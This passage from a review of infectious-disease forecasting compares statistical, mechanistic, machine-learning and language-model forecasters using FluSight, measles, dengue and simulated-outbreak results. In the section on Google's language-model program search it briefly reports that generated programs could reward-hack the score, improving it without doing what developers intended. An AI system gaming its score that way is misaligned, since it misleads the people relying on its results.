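| LSTM, direct | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| LSTM, iterative | 0.121 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
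| Chronos (T5-base version) | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| Time-LLM | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

The mixture, Jafari and colleagues' own design, did best. It learns how to combine the forecasts of several pretrained models. Its mean squared error was 13% below that of PatchTST without pretraining, or about 7% below after taking square roots. The two LSTMs show how iterative forecasts deteriorate over longer horizons. The iterative LSTM was more accurate than the other at one week but clearly less accurate at four.

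Pretraining improved forecasts most at three and four weeks ahead. Hospitalization data gave the largest improvement, which fits Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining works best with data related to influenza. But pretraining on Californian road traffic gave more than 60% of the same improvement, so most of the benefit probably has little to do with disease. Frequent retraining helped just as much as pretraining. Refitting PatchTST every ten weeks instead of every 200, with no pretraining, also reduced its average error to 0.422.

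The comparison covers only single-number forecasts, and ARIMA is the only ordinary statistical model in it, so it can't show whether any of these networks would give well-calibrated ranges or beat the better entries in a forecast hub.

Chronos was also at a disadvantage because Jafari and colleagues used it without any training on influenza, while PatchTST was trained on years of influenza data. Newer pretrained models did better in *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark with many epidemic datasets, where Chronos-2 and TimesFM had the lowest median errors. They did best on airborne and droplet diseases, which follow more regular patterns. Classical models were better for diseases that spread through direct contact or through carriers such as mosquitoes.

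### Language models as forecasters

Time-LLM, near the bottom of the table, uses a language model, the old and small GPT-2. It converts stretches of numbers into a form GPT-2 can process, then converts the output back into numbers. The paper that introduced it reported excellent results on influenza, but the benchmark tested forecasts of one national series 24 to 60 weeks ahead. Health agencies rarely need forecasts that far ahead, and Time-LLM's advantage disappeared at one to four weeks.

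A language model may be more useful for non-numerical information. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PandemicLLM, which reads a description of about 300 words for each state and week. The text covers the population, the health system, current restrictions and what scientists know about new variants. A recurrent network encodes the hospitalization counts separately. The model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA2, then assigns a probability to each of five trends, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

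In a 16-week test across all 50 states, the largest version picked the right trend 57% of the time one week ahead, compared with 47% for a naive baseline. At three weeks, the figures were 49% and 34%. Information about variants seems to have helped. When a new variant spread in late 2022, adding its description reduced the mid-sized version's error by 28%. But the other trained models in the comparison received only numbers, so the test doesn't show how much the text helped and how much the language model did.

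PandemicLLM's probabilities were less impressive. On the Brier score, which penalizes the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, the largest version did slightly worse than the naive baseline at one week. The mid-sized version was overconfident. Predictions it made with at least 85% confidence were right only 73% of the time at one week and 64% at three, which weakens Du and colleagues' recommendation to act on the model's most confident predictions. The published paper, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), extends the test to 19 months. It used three versions of the model trained on progressively larger datasets, according to the review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025).

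Language models have given mixed results when they forecast from the numbers alone. *EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and Gu, 2025) adapted one to continue sequences of case counts and mobility data as if they were text, and *T-LLM* (2026) used a small time-series model to teach one to forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study that removed the language model from several such systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model for 111 forecasting tasks covering 79 diseases. The model ranked above all six conventional models overall, but only its lead over gradient-boosted trees was statistically significant, and it was clearly worse than some of the six on blood-borne infections.

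Several newer systems give the language model a narrower job. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) uses two language-model agents to forecast hand, foot and mouth disease. One estimates how current events will affect transmission. The other produces a central forecast and an uncertainty score, which a fixed formula turns into a prediction interval. The 90% intervals contained between 85% and 100% of outcomes, depending on the model used.

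*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much people in each age group will mix next week, then feeds those estimates into an epidemic model to calculate infections. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 1,298, compared with 2,443 when the contact estimates came from mobility data. The remaining failures came mainly from forecasts made just before a lockdown, which assumed that the old rules would continue. Google's flu forecaster instead uses a language model to write the forecasting software.

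### Few seasons and distribution shift

State-level data on US influenza hospitalizations begin only in 2020, as Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*. A forecasting team at Carnegie Mellon University discarded the first two seasons because the pandemic had distorted them. That left two seasons to train on for the winter of 2024–25, according to Shemetov and Weber (2025) in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*. Two seasons in 50 states give thousands of weekly counts, but counts in different states tend to rise and fall together, so the training data are much closer to two examples of a flu season than to a hundred.

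Jafari and colleagues found that using 20 years of data instead of three reduced the four-week error of one transformer-based model from 1.04 to 0.75, although its one-week error rose slightly. When only three years of hospital data were available, a very small LSTM beat PatchTST by 27%. Related data can partly make up for a short record. Meyer and colleagues added ten seasons to two seasons of hospital data by inferring them from records of influenza-like illness.

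A longer record is less useful if conditions have changed since the older data were collected. Distribution shift is any change that makes new data unlike the data a model was trained on. Case counts can move outside the range in the training data, or stay within it but reflect a different amount of disease, for example because fewer hospitals report them.

The 2024–25 flu season may have combined an unusual epidemic with a change in reporting. Shemetov and Weber describe the season as the worst in 15 years and very different from the two before it. Emergency visits rose less sharply than reported admissions, so they suspected that part of the increase came from a change in reporting. Their COVID-19 forecasts went wrong in the other direction. Early that season, a model based on past winters predicted far too many admissions in states that had no winter wave. The model was a simple seasonal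 average, but a neural network trained on the same winters could make the same mistake.

Moving a network to a new place causes a milder shift. In Jafari and colleagues' test, PatchTST's one-week error was 31% higher on regions it hadn't trained on. Frequent retraining helps with gradual changes but can't prepare a network for an abrupt one. *A Mechanism-Disentangled Two-Stage Forecasting Framework* (2026) tries to limit the damage by separately learning the stable seasonal pattern from before the pandemic.

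### Revised data and leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is tested using information that a live forecaster would not have had. Revised data are a common source. In the region with 80 admissions last week and 100 this week, suppose that hospitals have so far reported only 80 of this week's 100, and that 120 patients will arrive next week. The small network from the start of this section, which adds half of any rise to the latest count, forecasts 80 admissions from the live data and 110 from the revised data. The baseline, which repeats the latest count, forecasts 80 and 100.

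| Data used | This week's count | Network's forecast | Network's error | Baseline's forecast | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Revised | 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The network is no better than the baseline in live use, but it appears to halve the baseline's error when both use revised data. The reduction would appear to be three quarters if a researcher compared the network's forecast from revised data with the baseline's live forecast.

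Shemetov and Weber saw this effect with real data. They gave one of their ordinary statistical models the revised counts to see how much perfect knowledge of recent weeks would help, and it generally beat every other model by a good margin.

Training on revised data also causes errors in live use. The most recent week is complete in revised data but often incomplete in live counts, so the network may forecast a slowdown that isn't happening. If a team trains on archived first reports instead, the network can learn how many patients are usually missing from early counts.

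A careless split between training and test data can be just as misleading. Suppose each example uses eight weeks of data to predict the next four, and the examples are split at random. A test example that starts in week 10 has weeks 18 to 21 as its answers. If the example that starts in week 11 is in the training set, the network has already trained on three of those four answers, because that example's answers are weeks 19 to 22. Jafari and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by date, and they used each series as it stood on the forecast date.

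Pretraining can leak information even when the training and test data are split correctly. Jafari and colleagues' hospital data cover about three recent seasons, which probably overlap with the weeks in their main test. Unless they also cut off the pretraining data before those weeks, some of the benefit of hospital data may come from pretraining on the test period.

The risk of leakage is greater with language models, because their training text may describe the epidemic they are asked to forecast. The system that estimated contacts between age groups used only information available by each forecast date, but the language model may already have learned how people behaved in that wave. Wu and colleagues checked for memorized counts by asking their model, before any fine-tuning, for the number of cases in each test month. Accurate answers would have suggested leakage. That check can't detect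 vaguer memories, such as which winter was severe.

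## Which kind of model has done better in live forecasting seasons?

No kind of model has consistently done better than the others in live forecasting. Statistical, mechanistic and machine-learning models have all ranked near the top of a forecast hub, and ensembles have had the steadiest record. Live seasons are the fairest test available because no team can use later data.

### Ten seasons of FluSight

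The longest live record comes from FluSight, CDC's influenza project. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, compared statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models over ten seasons. In the six seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20, teams forecast the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally did better than mechanistic or machine-learning ones. In the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, teams forecast hospital admissions, and no type of model was consistently ahead.

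Statistical models may have lost their lead because the record of hospital admissions was short. But machine-learning models also need data from past seasons, so the short record doesn't explain why they caught up.

The scoring changed as well. For the earlier seasons, Hines and colleagues used a measure based on the logarithmic score, in effect the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual outcomes. A model that gave one outcome a 50% chance and the next a 2% chance would score 10%, rather than the ordinary average of 26%, so a few confident misses can sharply lower a model's score for the season. For admissions, they used the relative weighted interval score (relative WIS, where below 1 is better than the baseline) on log-transformed counts, which penalizes such misses less. This change alone could have improved the standing of a type of model whose ranges were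 often too narrow.

Each season also has few models to compare. Hines and colleagues used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the models and checks whether one type ranks higher than chance would explain. If a season had three mechanistic and three machine-learning models of equal skill, one type or the other would take the top three places by chance one time in ten, so even that result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Real seasons have more models, but the test could still miss a modest advantage for one type.

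Experience may matter as much as the type of model. Teams that had taken part in FluSight for more years tended to be more accurate, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. This may be because teams learn from their mistakes or because weaker teams drop out. Either way, a type of model that is popular with newcomers will look worse than it is.

Hines and colleagues found that CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. The table shows its rank in four recent seasons. The figures for the two earliest seasons come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

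| Season | Ensemble's rank | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2nd | 6 of 23 |
| 2022–23 | 5th | 12 of 18 |
| 2023–24 | 2nd | 19 of 28 |
| 2025–26 | 7th | at least 12 of 39 |

In 2021–22, most teams forecast less accurately than a baseline that repeats last week's number of admissions. Results against this baseline have improved since then, possibly because teams have more data on admissions. But the baseline is also harder to beat in some seasons, because repeating the latest count is a very good forecast when admissions stay flat for weeks.

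### Flusion and the 2023–24 season

In 2023–24 the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models that CDC evaluated, all except Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Flusion combines two gradient-boosting models with a Bayesian autoregressive model, which predicts the next count from a weighted sum of recent ones (Ray and colleagues, 2025). It contains no transmission equations or neural network.

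Gradient boosting builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. Suppose the trees so far predict a 20% rise in admissions whenever admissions rose the week before. In one training week, admissions actually rose by 30%, so the error is 10 percentage points. The next tree is fitted to errors like this one, and might show that forecasts made shortly before Christmas are too low by 8 points on average. The algorithm adds only a fraction of that correction, perhaps a tenth, which raises the pre-Christmas forecast from 20% to 20.8%. The final forecast combines hundreds of trees and reflects many such patterns, so no single tree has much influence on it.

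A tree can only return values based on outcomes in its training data, so a tree-based model that forecasts raw admissions can't predict a record number. Modellers often have the trees forecast the change in admissions instead. The changes in a record season may still fall within the range of the training data, because admissions can reach a new high without rising faster than they have before.

Flusion's success may owe more to its data than to its algorithms. The team trained it on several surveillance series and many places at once, including series that go back further than hospital admissions, and their experiments showed that this was critical to its accuracy. A neural network trained on the same data might have done as well. Forecasting hubs score whole entries, so their rankings can't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from its algorithm and how much from its data.

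CDC found that the ensemble's relative WIS varied less across jurisdictions that season than any other model's, including Flusion's, and that the ensemble beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Scores were generally worse in less populous places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. An official there might reasonably have preferred the ensemble's consistency to Flusion's slightly better average across the country.

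### What counts as AI

Flusion was an AI model under CDC's keyword rules for 2023–24, because the AI keywords included "lightGBM", a gradient-boosting program, as well as "Bayesian". CDC classed a model as statistical if it matched words such as "ARIMA" or "regression", or if it matched no mechanistic or AI keyword. CDC asked teams to review their labels and didn't use the labels in scoring.

These rules mix very different methods, as some typical cases show.

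| Model | Deciding keywords | Label | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR model with Bayesian fitting | "SEIR", "Bayesian" | Mechanistic and AI | No |
| Time-series model with Bayesian fitting | "time-series", "Bayesian" | Statistical and AI | No |
| Gradient-boosted trees | "lightGBM" | AI | No |
| Long short-term memory network | "lstm" | AI | Yes |

A high FluSight ranking for AI therefore does not necessarily mean that deep learning did well, since the forecasts could have come from an SEIR model.

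Even a real neural network's forecasts can depend on a mechanistic model. Reich Lab's *GLEAM_AI Flu Forecasting Model* describes a FluSight entry from Northeastern University and the University of California San Diego as a deep network trained to mimic another entry, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which simulates how travellers carry a disease from place to place. If the network mimics the simulator well, its forecasts depend on the simulator's assumptions about transmission, but the only one of CDC's keywords in the short description is "deep".

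Influpaint, from the University of North Carolina, gives more direct evidence on deep learning. It treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one axis, places along the other and brightness showing the number of admissions. It uses a diffusion model, as many image generators do. During training, the developers add random noise to images of past seasons, and the network learns to remove it. It can then turn random noise into a new, plausible season. To make a forecast, it keeps the data from the weeks that have already happened and fills in the rest. Repeating this many times gives a range of outcomes.

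*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that Influpaint's live forecasts improved substantially between 2022 and 2025. In 2024–25 they were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident, so outcomes fell outside the stated ranges too often. The best training set for the network was 70% simulated epidemics and 30% surveillance data. Influpaint's record shows that a deep network can compete in live use, but one entry isn't enough to show that deep networks in general do better than simpler methods.

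### Google's model and the 2025–26 season

In 2025–26, 34 teams entered 53 models in FluSight, and 39 had enough forecasts for CDC to rank them. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranked the agency's own ensemble 7th. Google came first, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026).

Google also entered CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common winter infection. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts were the most accurate on average that season for all three viruses. Both work at Google, and Google Research (2026) notes that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, was a consultant on the project. These ties are less of a concern for influenza, because CDC scored those forecasts itself.

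The winning entry, which CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists as Google_SAI-FluEns, is an ensemble of forecasting programs that a language model wrote. Google's system, ERA, gives the language model a description of the task, some data and a score to improve, such as WIS. The language model writes a program, and ERA runs it on past weeks and scores its forecasts. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far and prompts the language model for a better version. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

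Always picking the best program would be a mistake, because small changes to it may soon stop helping. ERA instead picks the program *i* with the highest value of

$$r_i+\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V_i}$$

where *r* is the program's rank, scaled here from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *n* is the number of programs so far. *V* counts the program and all the later programs that descend from it, *N* is the sum of *V* over all programs, and *c* sets how much the system explores. Google used a *c* of 1.

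Suppose there are 100 programs and *N* is 500. The best program already has 19 descendants, so its *V* is 20 and its value is 1 + 0.01, or 1.01. The ninth-best program has a rank score of 0.92 and no descendants, so its value is 0.92 + 0.11, or 1.03. ERA therefore works on the ninth-best program next. If that doesn't lead to better programs, its value drops and ERA returns to another branch.

How much this search helps depends on the language model. In one influenza test, the best of 1,000 separate attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro had a WIS of 92.4, while a search of only 128 programs reached 72.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 85.0 and 84.6. These scores come from the same weeks the system used to choose its programs, so they overstate how well the programs would forecast new weeks.

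The language model can also build on existing models. In Google's earlier work on COVID-19, it wrote its own versions of eight hub models from their short public descriptions, then wrote 26 programs that each combined two of them. On past data, 11 of the 26 beat both of the models they combined. A seasonal average and an autoregressive model, both very simple, appeared most often in the best combinations. One good combination joined the autoregressive model to a renewal model, which represents transmission.

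ERA can therefore write programs with mechanistic parts, and some of the programs in the flu ensemble may well have them. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, describe the programs behind the live forecasts as methodologically diverse. They also used an automated judge to check that programs followed their intended scientific theory, because a program meant to be an SEIR model could otherwise drift into something else that scored better. Boosted trees were probably used in the project too, because Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a page from the Carnegie Mellon forecasting group, lists a second Google entry called FluBoostQR. Google's win is evidence for a way of searching for and combining models, but it can't settle whether mechanistic or machine-learned models forecast better.

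The search also needs a score that programs can't exploit. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a log scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing what its developers want.

Google's live result is much stronger evidence than its earlier test, which used revised data from the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. In that test, its model's average WIS was 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's, but *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* found that the two performed about equally well wherever revisions had changed the latest count by 1% or less. For the live season, Google also switched from selecting one program at a time to combining several.

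These results cover only one season for each disease. Flusion competed again in 2025–26 but did not finish first. CDC also left out of the ranking any model that submitted less than 75% of the possible forecasts. The excluded models included a renewal model from CDC's forecasting center and MDPredict-SIRS, whose name refers to a version of SIR in which people lose their immunity. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well these two mechanistic models forecast when they did take part.

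### Why ensembles do well, and where they don't

No type of model has dominated the COVID-19 Forecast Hub either. Its best individual entries have included an autoregressive model, gradient-boosted trees and a renewal model, according to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. If these models make different mistakes, combining them in an ensemble can cancel out some of the errors.

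The benefit depends on how different the mistakes really are. Suppose *K* forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If ten forecasts each have a typical error of 20 patients and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 15, and adding another 90 models with the same correlation would only reduce it to about 14. Hubs usually take the median instead of the average, but shared errors limit a median in much the same way.

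*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that shared errors were a real problem for the COVID-19 hub's case forecasts, which the hub later stopped collecting. Many of the models mixed several approaches but relied on similar mathematics. Nearly all of them used the same reported cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and only a few teams added other data, such as wastewater or search data. Models classified as different types therefore tended to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. A new model that is slightly worse on average but makes different mistakes could improve an ensemble more than another good model of a familiar kind.

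In 2024–25, a German hub collected live forecasts from eight models in all, covering visits to general practitioners for respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026) reports that most models beat simple benchmarks and that their forecast ranges were generally well calibrated. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike in earlier projects, didn't consistently beat the individual models. With so few models, a single good one can easily outperform the ensemble.

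The German models also used incomplete data, so each forecast began with a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest counts would be once all the reports had arrived. The nowcasts were mostly convincing, but some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. A nowcast uses data from past weeks to estimate how many reports are usually missing, so it can be wrong when a holiday changes how people seek care or how quickly doctors report.

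### Sudden rises and peaks

Live forecasts have been least reliable when an epidemic changes direction, and the American ensemble has repeatedly missed such changes. In 2023–24, its 50% range missed the rise in November and the decline in January. Coverage across the models that season was lowest in the forecasts of December 30, around the national peak. The errors were more serious in 2025–26, when admissions peaked at over 40,000 in the week ending December 27. CDC reports that neither the 50% nor the 95% range captured the late-December rise or the mid-January fall.

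In Germany, many models predicted that severe infections would start to fall in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. The predicted curves were also too flat.

A forecast curve can be flat simply because the forecaster doesn't know when the peak will come. Suppose a forecaster is sure that admissions will reach 200 in the peak week, 120 in the weeks on either side and 80 in the weeks beyond those, but thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5.

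| | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in week 3 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Peak in week 4 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Peak in week 5 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Median forecast | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The median forecast stays at 120 throughout, although the forecaster is certain that admissions will reach 200. A hospital that planned for the median would be 80 beds short at the peak if each patient needed a bed. The upper end of a wide enough range would include the peak, but the American ensemble's range was too narrow in late December 2025.

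Some teams instead forecast the timing of an outbreak directly. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) combine Google searches with surveillance data and have several machine-learning algorithms vote on whether an outbreak is about to start. The system ran live in all 50 states from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season. An earlier account, *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, reports that the system detected 98% of outbreak onsets, an average of five weeks ahead.

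Five weeks' warning would give hospitals time to arrange extra staff, whereas the FluSight ensemble responds too late to a sudden rise to do that. But a high detection rate is useful only if false alarms are rare. Influenza also returns almost every winter, so an alarm set to go off each November would detect many onsets. The fairest comparison would be with a fixed-date alarm like this, just as hubs compare their models with a forecast that repeats last week's count.

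## Which kind holds up when data are few, horizons are long or the disease is new?

Live hubs mostly test forecasts a few weeks ahead for diseases that return every winter. To test models on a two-year horizon, a short record or an unfamiliar disease, researchers have to use past or simulated outbreaks. Neural networks have done best in these tests when they had long records from many places, while simple statistical models have often done just as well or better with short records. But several of the tests gave some models much better information than others, which makes the results hard to compare.

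### Two decades of measles

Before vaccination, large cities in England and Wales usually had a big measles outbreak every other year. *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* (Madden, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses two-weekly counts from 1,452 cities and towns between 1944 and 1965 to compare a neural network with time-series SIR (TSIR), a mechanistic model suited to such data.

TSIR moves forward in two-week steps. It predicts new cases *I* from current cases and the number of susceptible people *S*, then adds births *B* and removes the people who have just caught the disease:

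$$E[I_{t+1}]=\beta_{t+1}I_t^{\alpha}S_t,\qquad S_{t+1}=S_t+B_{t+1}-I_{t+1}$$

The transmission rate β changes with the season, and the exponent α is a correction that is usually close to 1. Suppose a city has 2,000 cases and 40,000 susceptible people, with 1,000 births in each step, an α of 1 and a β of 1/40,000. The model predicts 2,000 cases in the next step. After those infections and 1,000 births, 39,000 people are susceptible, so the model predicts 1,950 cases in the following step. A baby boom would add susceptible people faster and bring the next outbreak forward.

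A long measles record also lets a modeller correct for unreported infections. Almost every child caught measles, so over the years the number of infections had to match the number of births. If a city recorded 60,000 births and 30,000 cases, it reported about half of its infections. The modeller can then work out how the number of susceptible people rose and fell.

The neural network used births, population and past cases in the town being forecast, the ten nearest towns and the seven cities with more than 300,000 people. Madden and colleagues trained a separate network for each horizon, from two weeks to two years. They used data from 1949 to 1961 for training and the years that followed for testing.

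In forecasts two weeks ahead, the network was clearly better than TSIR in small towns and about as good in the largest cities. Beyond eight weeks its advantage grew, and was greatest in the large cities. The results were similar when the training data ended a year earlier or later.

The network's success in small towns probably has more to do with its inputs than its design. Measles dies out in a small town and then returns from somewhere else. The TSIR model used only the town's own cases, so it could not predict that return, while the network had counts from the surrounding area.

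The setup of the long-range comparison also favoured the network. TSIR forecast iteratively, taking 52 steps to reach two years, while the network predicted each horizon directly. Madden and colleagues fitted TSIR to one city at a time, using the five years before the target date, excluding the forecast period. For a two-year forecast, that left three years of data, or one and a half of the usual two-year cycles. They also chose the network's size and other settings by its error on the test years, which somewhat inflates its scores.

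In *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022) had already forecast the same disease with LASSO, a much simpler machine-learning method that fits a regression and drops inputs of little value. By combining data from several major cities, it forecast as well as TSIR at short to medium range in England and Wales. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning from many places at once, which doesn't require a deep network.

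The network did worse with a shorter record. Madden and colleagues trained one version only on data from before 1948, then tested it on London after a baby boom had shifted outbreaks from every year to every two years. It captured the new timing up to eight weeks ahead but predicted outbreak sizes poorly. Births were among its inputs, but it probably had too few years of data to learn how a change in births affects measles, an effect that TSIR includes in its equations.

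### Dengue with about ten years of data

Many health agencies have much less data than this. In Freetown, Sierra Leone, the dengue record covers 120 months, from 2015 to 2024, and averages 20 cases a month. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* (Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga, 2026) uses this record to compare several models, including a renewal model, a bidirectional LSTM and INGARCH, a statistical model for counts. The LSTM processes the previous 12 months of counts forwards and backwards. INGARCH predicts the next count from the season, the latest count and its own previous prediction.

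Each model had at least 48 months of training data and used only information from before the forecast date. The table gives the average log score over 32 forecasts at each horizon. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the actual count, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months | Coverage of 90% range, 3 months | Median width of that range |
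|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INGARCH | −3.72 | −3.58 | −3.60 | 88% | 31 cases |
| LSTM | −3.77 | −3.98 | −3.66 | 100% | 70 cases |
| Renewal | −3.88 | −4.11 | −4.15 | 97% | 125 cases |

Two months ahead, INGARCH typically assigned the actual count about one and a half times as much probability as the LSTM. On a larger set of 63 forecasts, INGARCH outperformed the LSTM by a statistically significant margin at every horizon. INGARCH has six parameters, while a single LSTM of the size Sesay and colleagues used has about 38,000 weights, so it's impressive that the LSTM came so close.

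On the forecasts for 2021–24 alone, the LSTM was best at one and three months ahead and INGARCH at two. The LSTM may have improved because it had more years to learn from. But this test had at most 24 forecasts per horizon, and the LSTM's leads over INGARCH were not statistically significant.

The LSTM beat the renewal model at all three horizons, but the renewal model was very basic. Its reproduction number followed the same seasonal pattern every year, so it couldn't adjust to a year of unusually high transmission. It also had no term for infections from outside the city, so after three months without a case it could only predict zero. In the eight outbreak months of the three-month test, its typical 90% range was over 1,000 cases wide, although any month with more than 32 cases counted as an outbreak. A renewal model whose reproduction number could change from month to month might have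 done much better.

Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, forecast dengue one month ahead in 14 provinces of northern Peru. They developed their models on data from 2010–17 and tested them on data from 2018–21. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) and checked whether each model could predict the first month each year when a province reached 50 cases per 100,000 people.

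| Model | WIS on log counts | Outbreak onsets detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ensemble | 0.34 | 82% | 6% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.36 | 64% | 4% |
| Baseline (repeats last month) | 0.38 | 91% | 55% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.39 | 73% | 3% |
| TimeGPT, a pretrained transformer | 0.41 | 91% | 8% |
| Bayesian climate model | 0.52 | 55% | 10% |

Both deep-learning models clearly beat the climate model on WIS, but neither beat the baseline. TimeGPT was much more useful than the baseline as an early warning, because the baseline gave a false alarm more than half the time. But the detection rates are all consistent with only 11 onsets, in which case TimeGPT detected just one more than the ensemble.

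Mills and colleagues call the climate model semi-mechanistic, but it is a regression that links cases to recent trends, temperature, rainfall and drought, and it doesn't represent transmission. They also assumed that the climate had the same effect in every province, whereas they fitted the deep-learning models to each province separately. The climate model's poor result is therefore weak evidence about compartmental models. Mills and colleagues suspect that mechanistic structure matters more at longer horizons, but a one-month test can't show whether it does.

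### Simulated outbreaks

Researchers can simulate many more epidemics than history provides. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) used Covasim, an agent-based model that simulates individual people and their contacts, to generate 324 outbreaks in a population of a million. The outbreaks combined three values for each of four disease characteristics, such as the chance that a case becomes severe, with four patterns of mobility.

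The study used 14 models, seven mechanistic and seven statistical, to forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead, with new forecasts every 20 days. None of the models was a neural network, so the study can show when transmission equations help but not how they compare with deep learning.

Each of the 14 models was the best at some point and the worst at another. The table shows the average percentage error for five of them, leaving out the worst 5% of each model's forecasts.

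| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% |
| SEIR with mobility data | 21% | 41% |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% |
| ARIMA | 32% | 135% |
| Baseline (average of the past week) | 55% | 100% |

The vector autoregression, which predicts patients, infections and mobility together, had the best average rank on WIS at both horizons. Its average error was still large because its forecasts, though usually very good, were occasionally very wrong.

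All seven mechanistic models ranked better on weighted interval score (WIS) at a 14-day horizon than at 7 days, while ARIMA and the other autoregressive models ranked worse. The changes were small, though. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the SEIR model moved from 0.38 to 0.37 and ARIMA from 0.31 to 0.36, so ARIMA still ranked slightly better.

The stage of the epidemic made a bigger difference. At 14 days, the vector autoregression had an average rank of 0.11 when the reproduction number was 3 or more, but 0.44 when it was between 0.5 and 0.8. The SEIR model was the best when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when the number was between 1.2 and 3. Fast growth is easy to extrapolate from recent counts, whereas in a steep decline it probably helps more to know that few susceptible people are left.

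Knowing more about the disease helped surprisingly little. An SIR model that used the simulator's average recovery times had an average WIS rank of 0.44 at 14 days, compared with 0.46 for one that had to estimate them from the hospital data. As with the two infections that shared a growth rate, different parameter values can give nearly the same two-week forecast.

Simulated data favour mechanistic models because the simulator is built on transmission. The outbreaks also began with almost everyone susceptible, as the mechanistic models assumed, and the counts had no delays or errors. Béchade and colleagues therefore repeated the test on COVID-19 in five countries in 2020. At 14 days, only one of the 14 models, a version of SIR with a hospital compartment, had a lower average percentage error than the baseline, by 31% to 38%. The mechanistic models also no longer gained consistently at the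 longer horizon. Three moved up in the WIS rankings, three moved down and one stayed the same.

The median forecast of all 14 models had the lowest error on the real data, 27% at 14 days. In the simulations, its error was reliably small when the individual forecasts were close together, and varied widely when they were far apart. An official can check how close the forecasts are before the outcome is known. But forecasts can also be close together because the models share a mistake, such as not accounting for a coming lockdown.

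### New COVID-19 waves over 223 days

In *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, Satwani and Mishra (2026) forecast daily COVID-19 cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan, holding back the 223 days from July 30, 2022 to March 9, 2023 for testing. A persistence forecast, which repeats the previous day's value, beat an SEIR model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and two hybrids in all four countries. One hybrid used machine learning to set the SEIR model's transmission rate, and the other used it to correct the SEIR model's output.

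| Average percentage error | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 7% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| SEIR | 100% | 57% | 79% | 90% |
| Hybrid, learned transmission rate | 100% | 57% | 79% | 89% |
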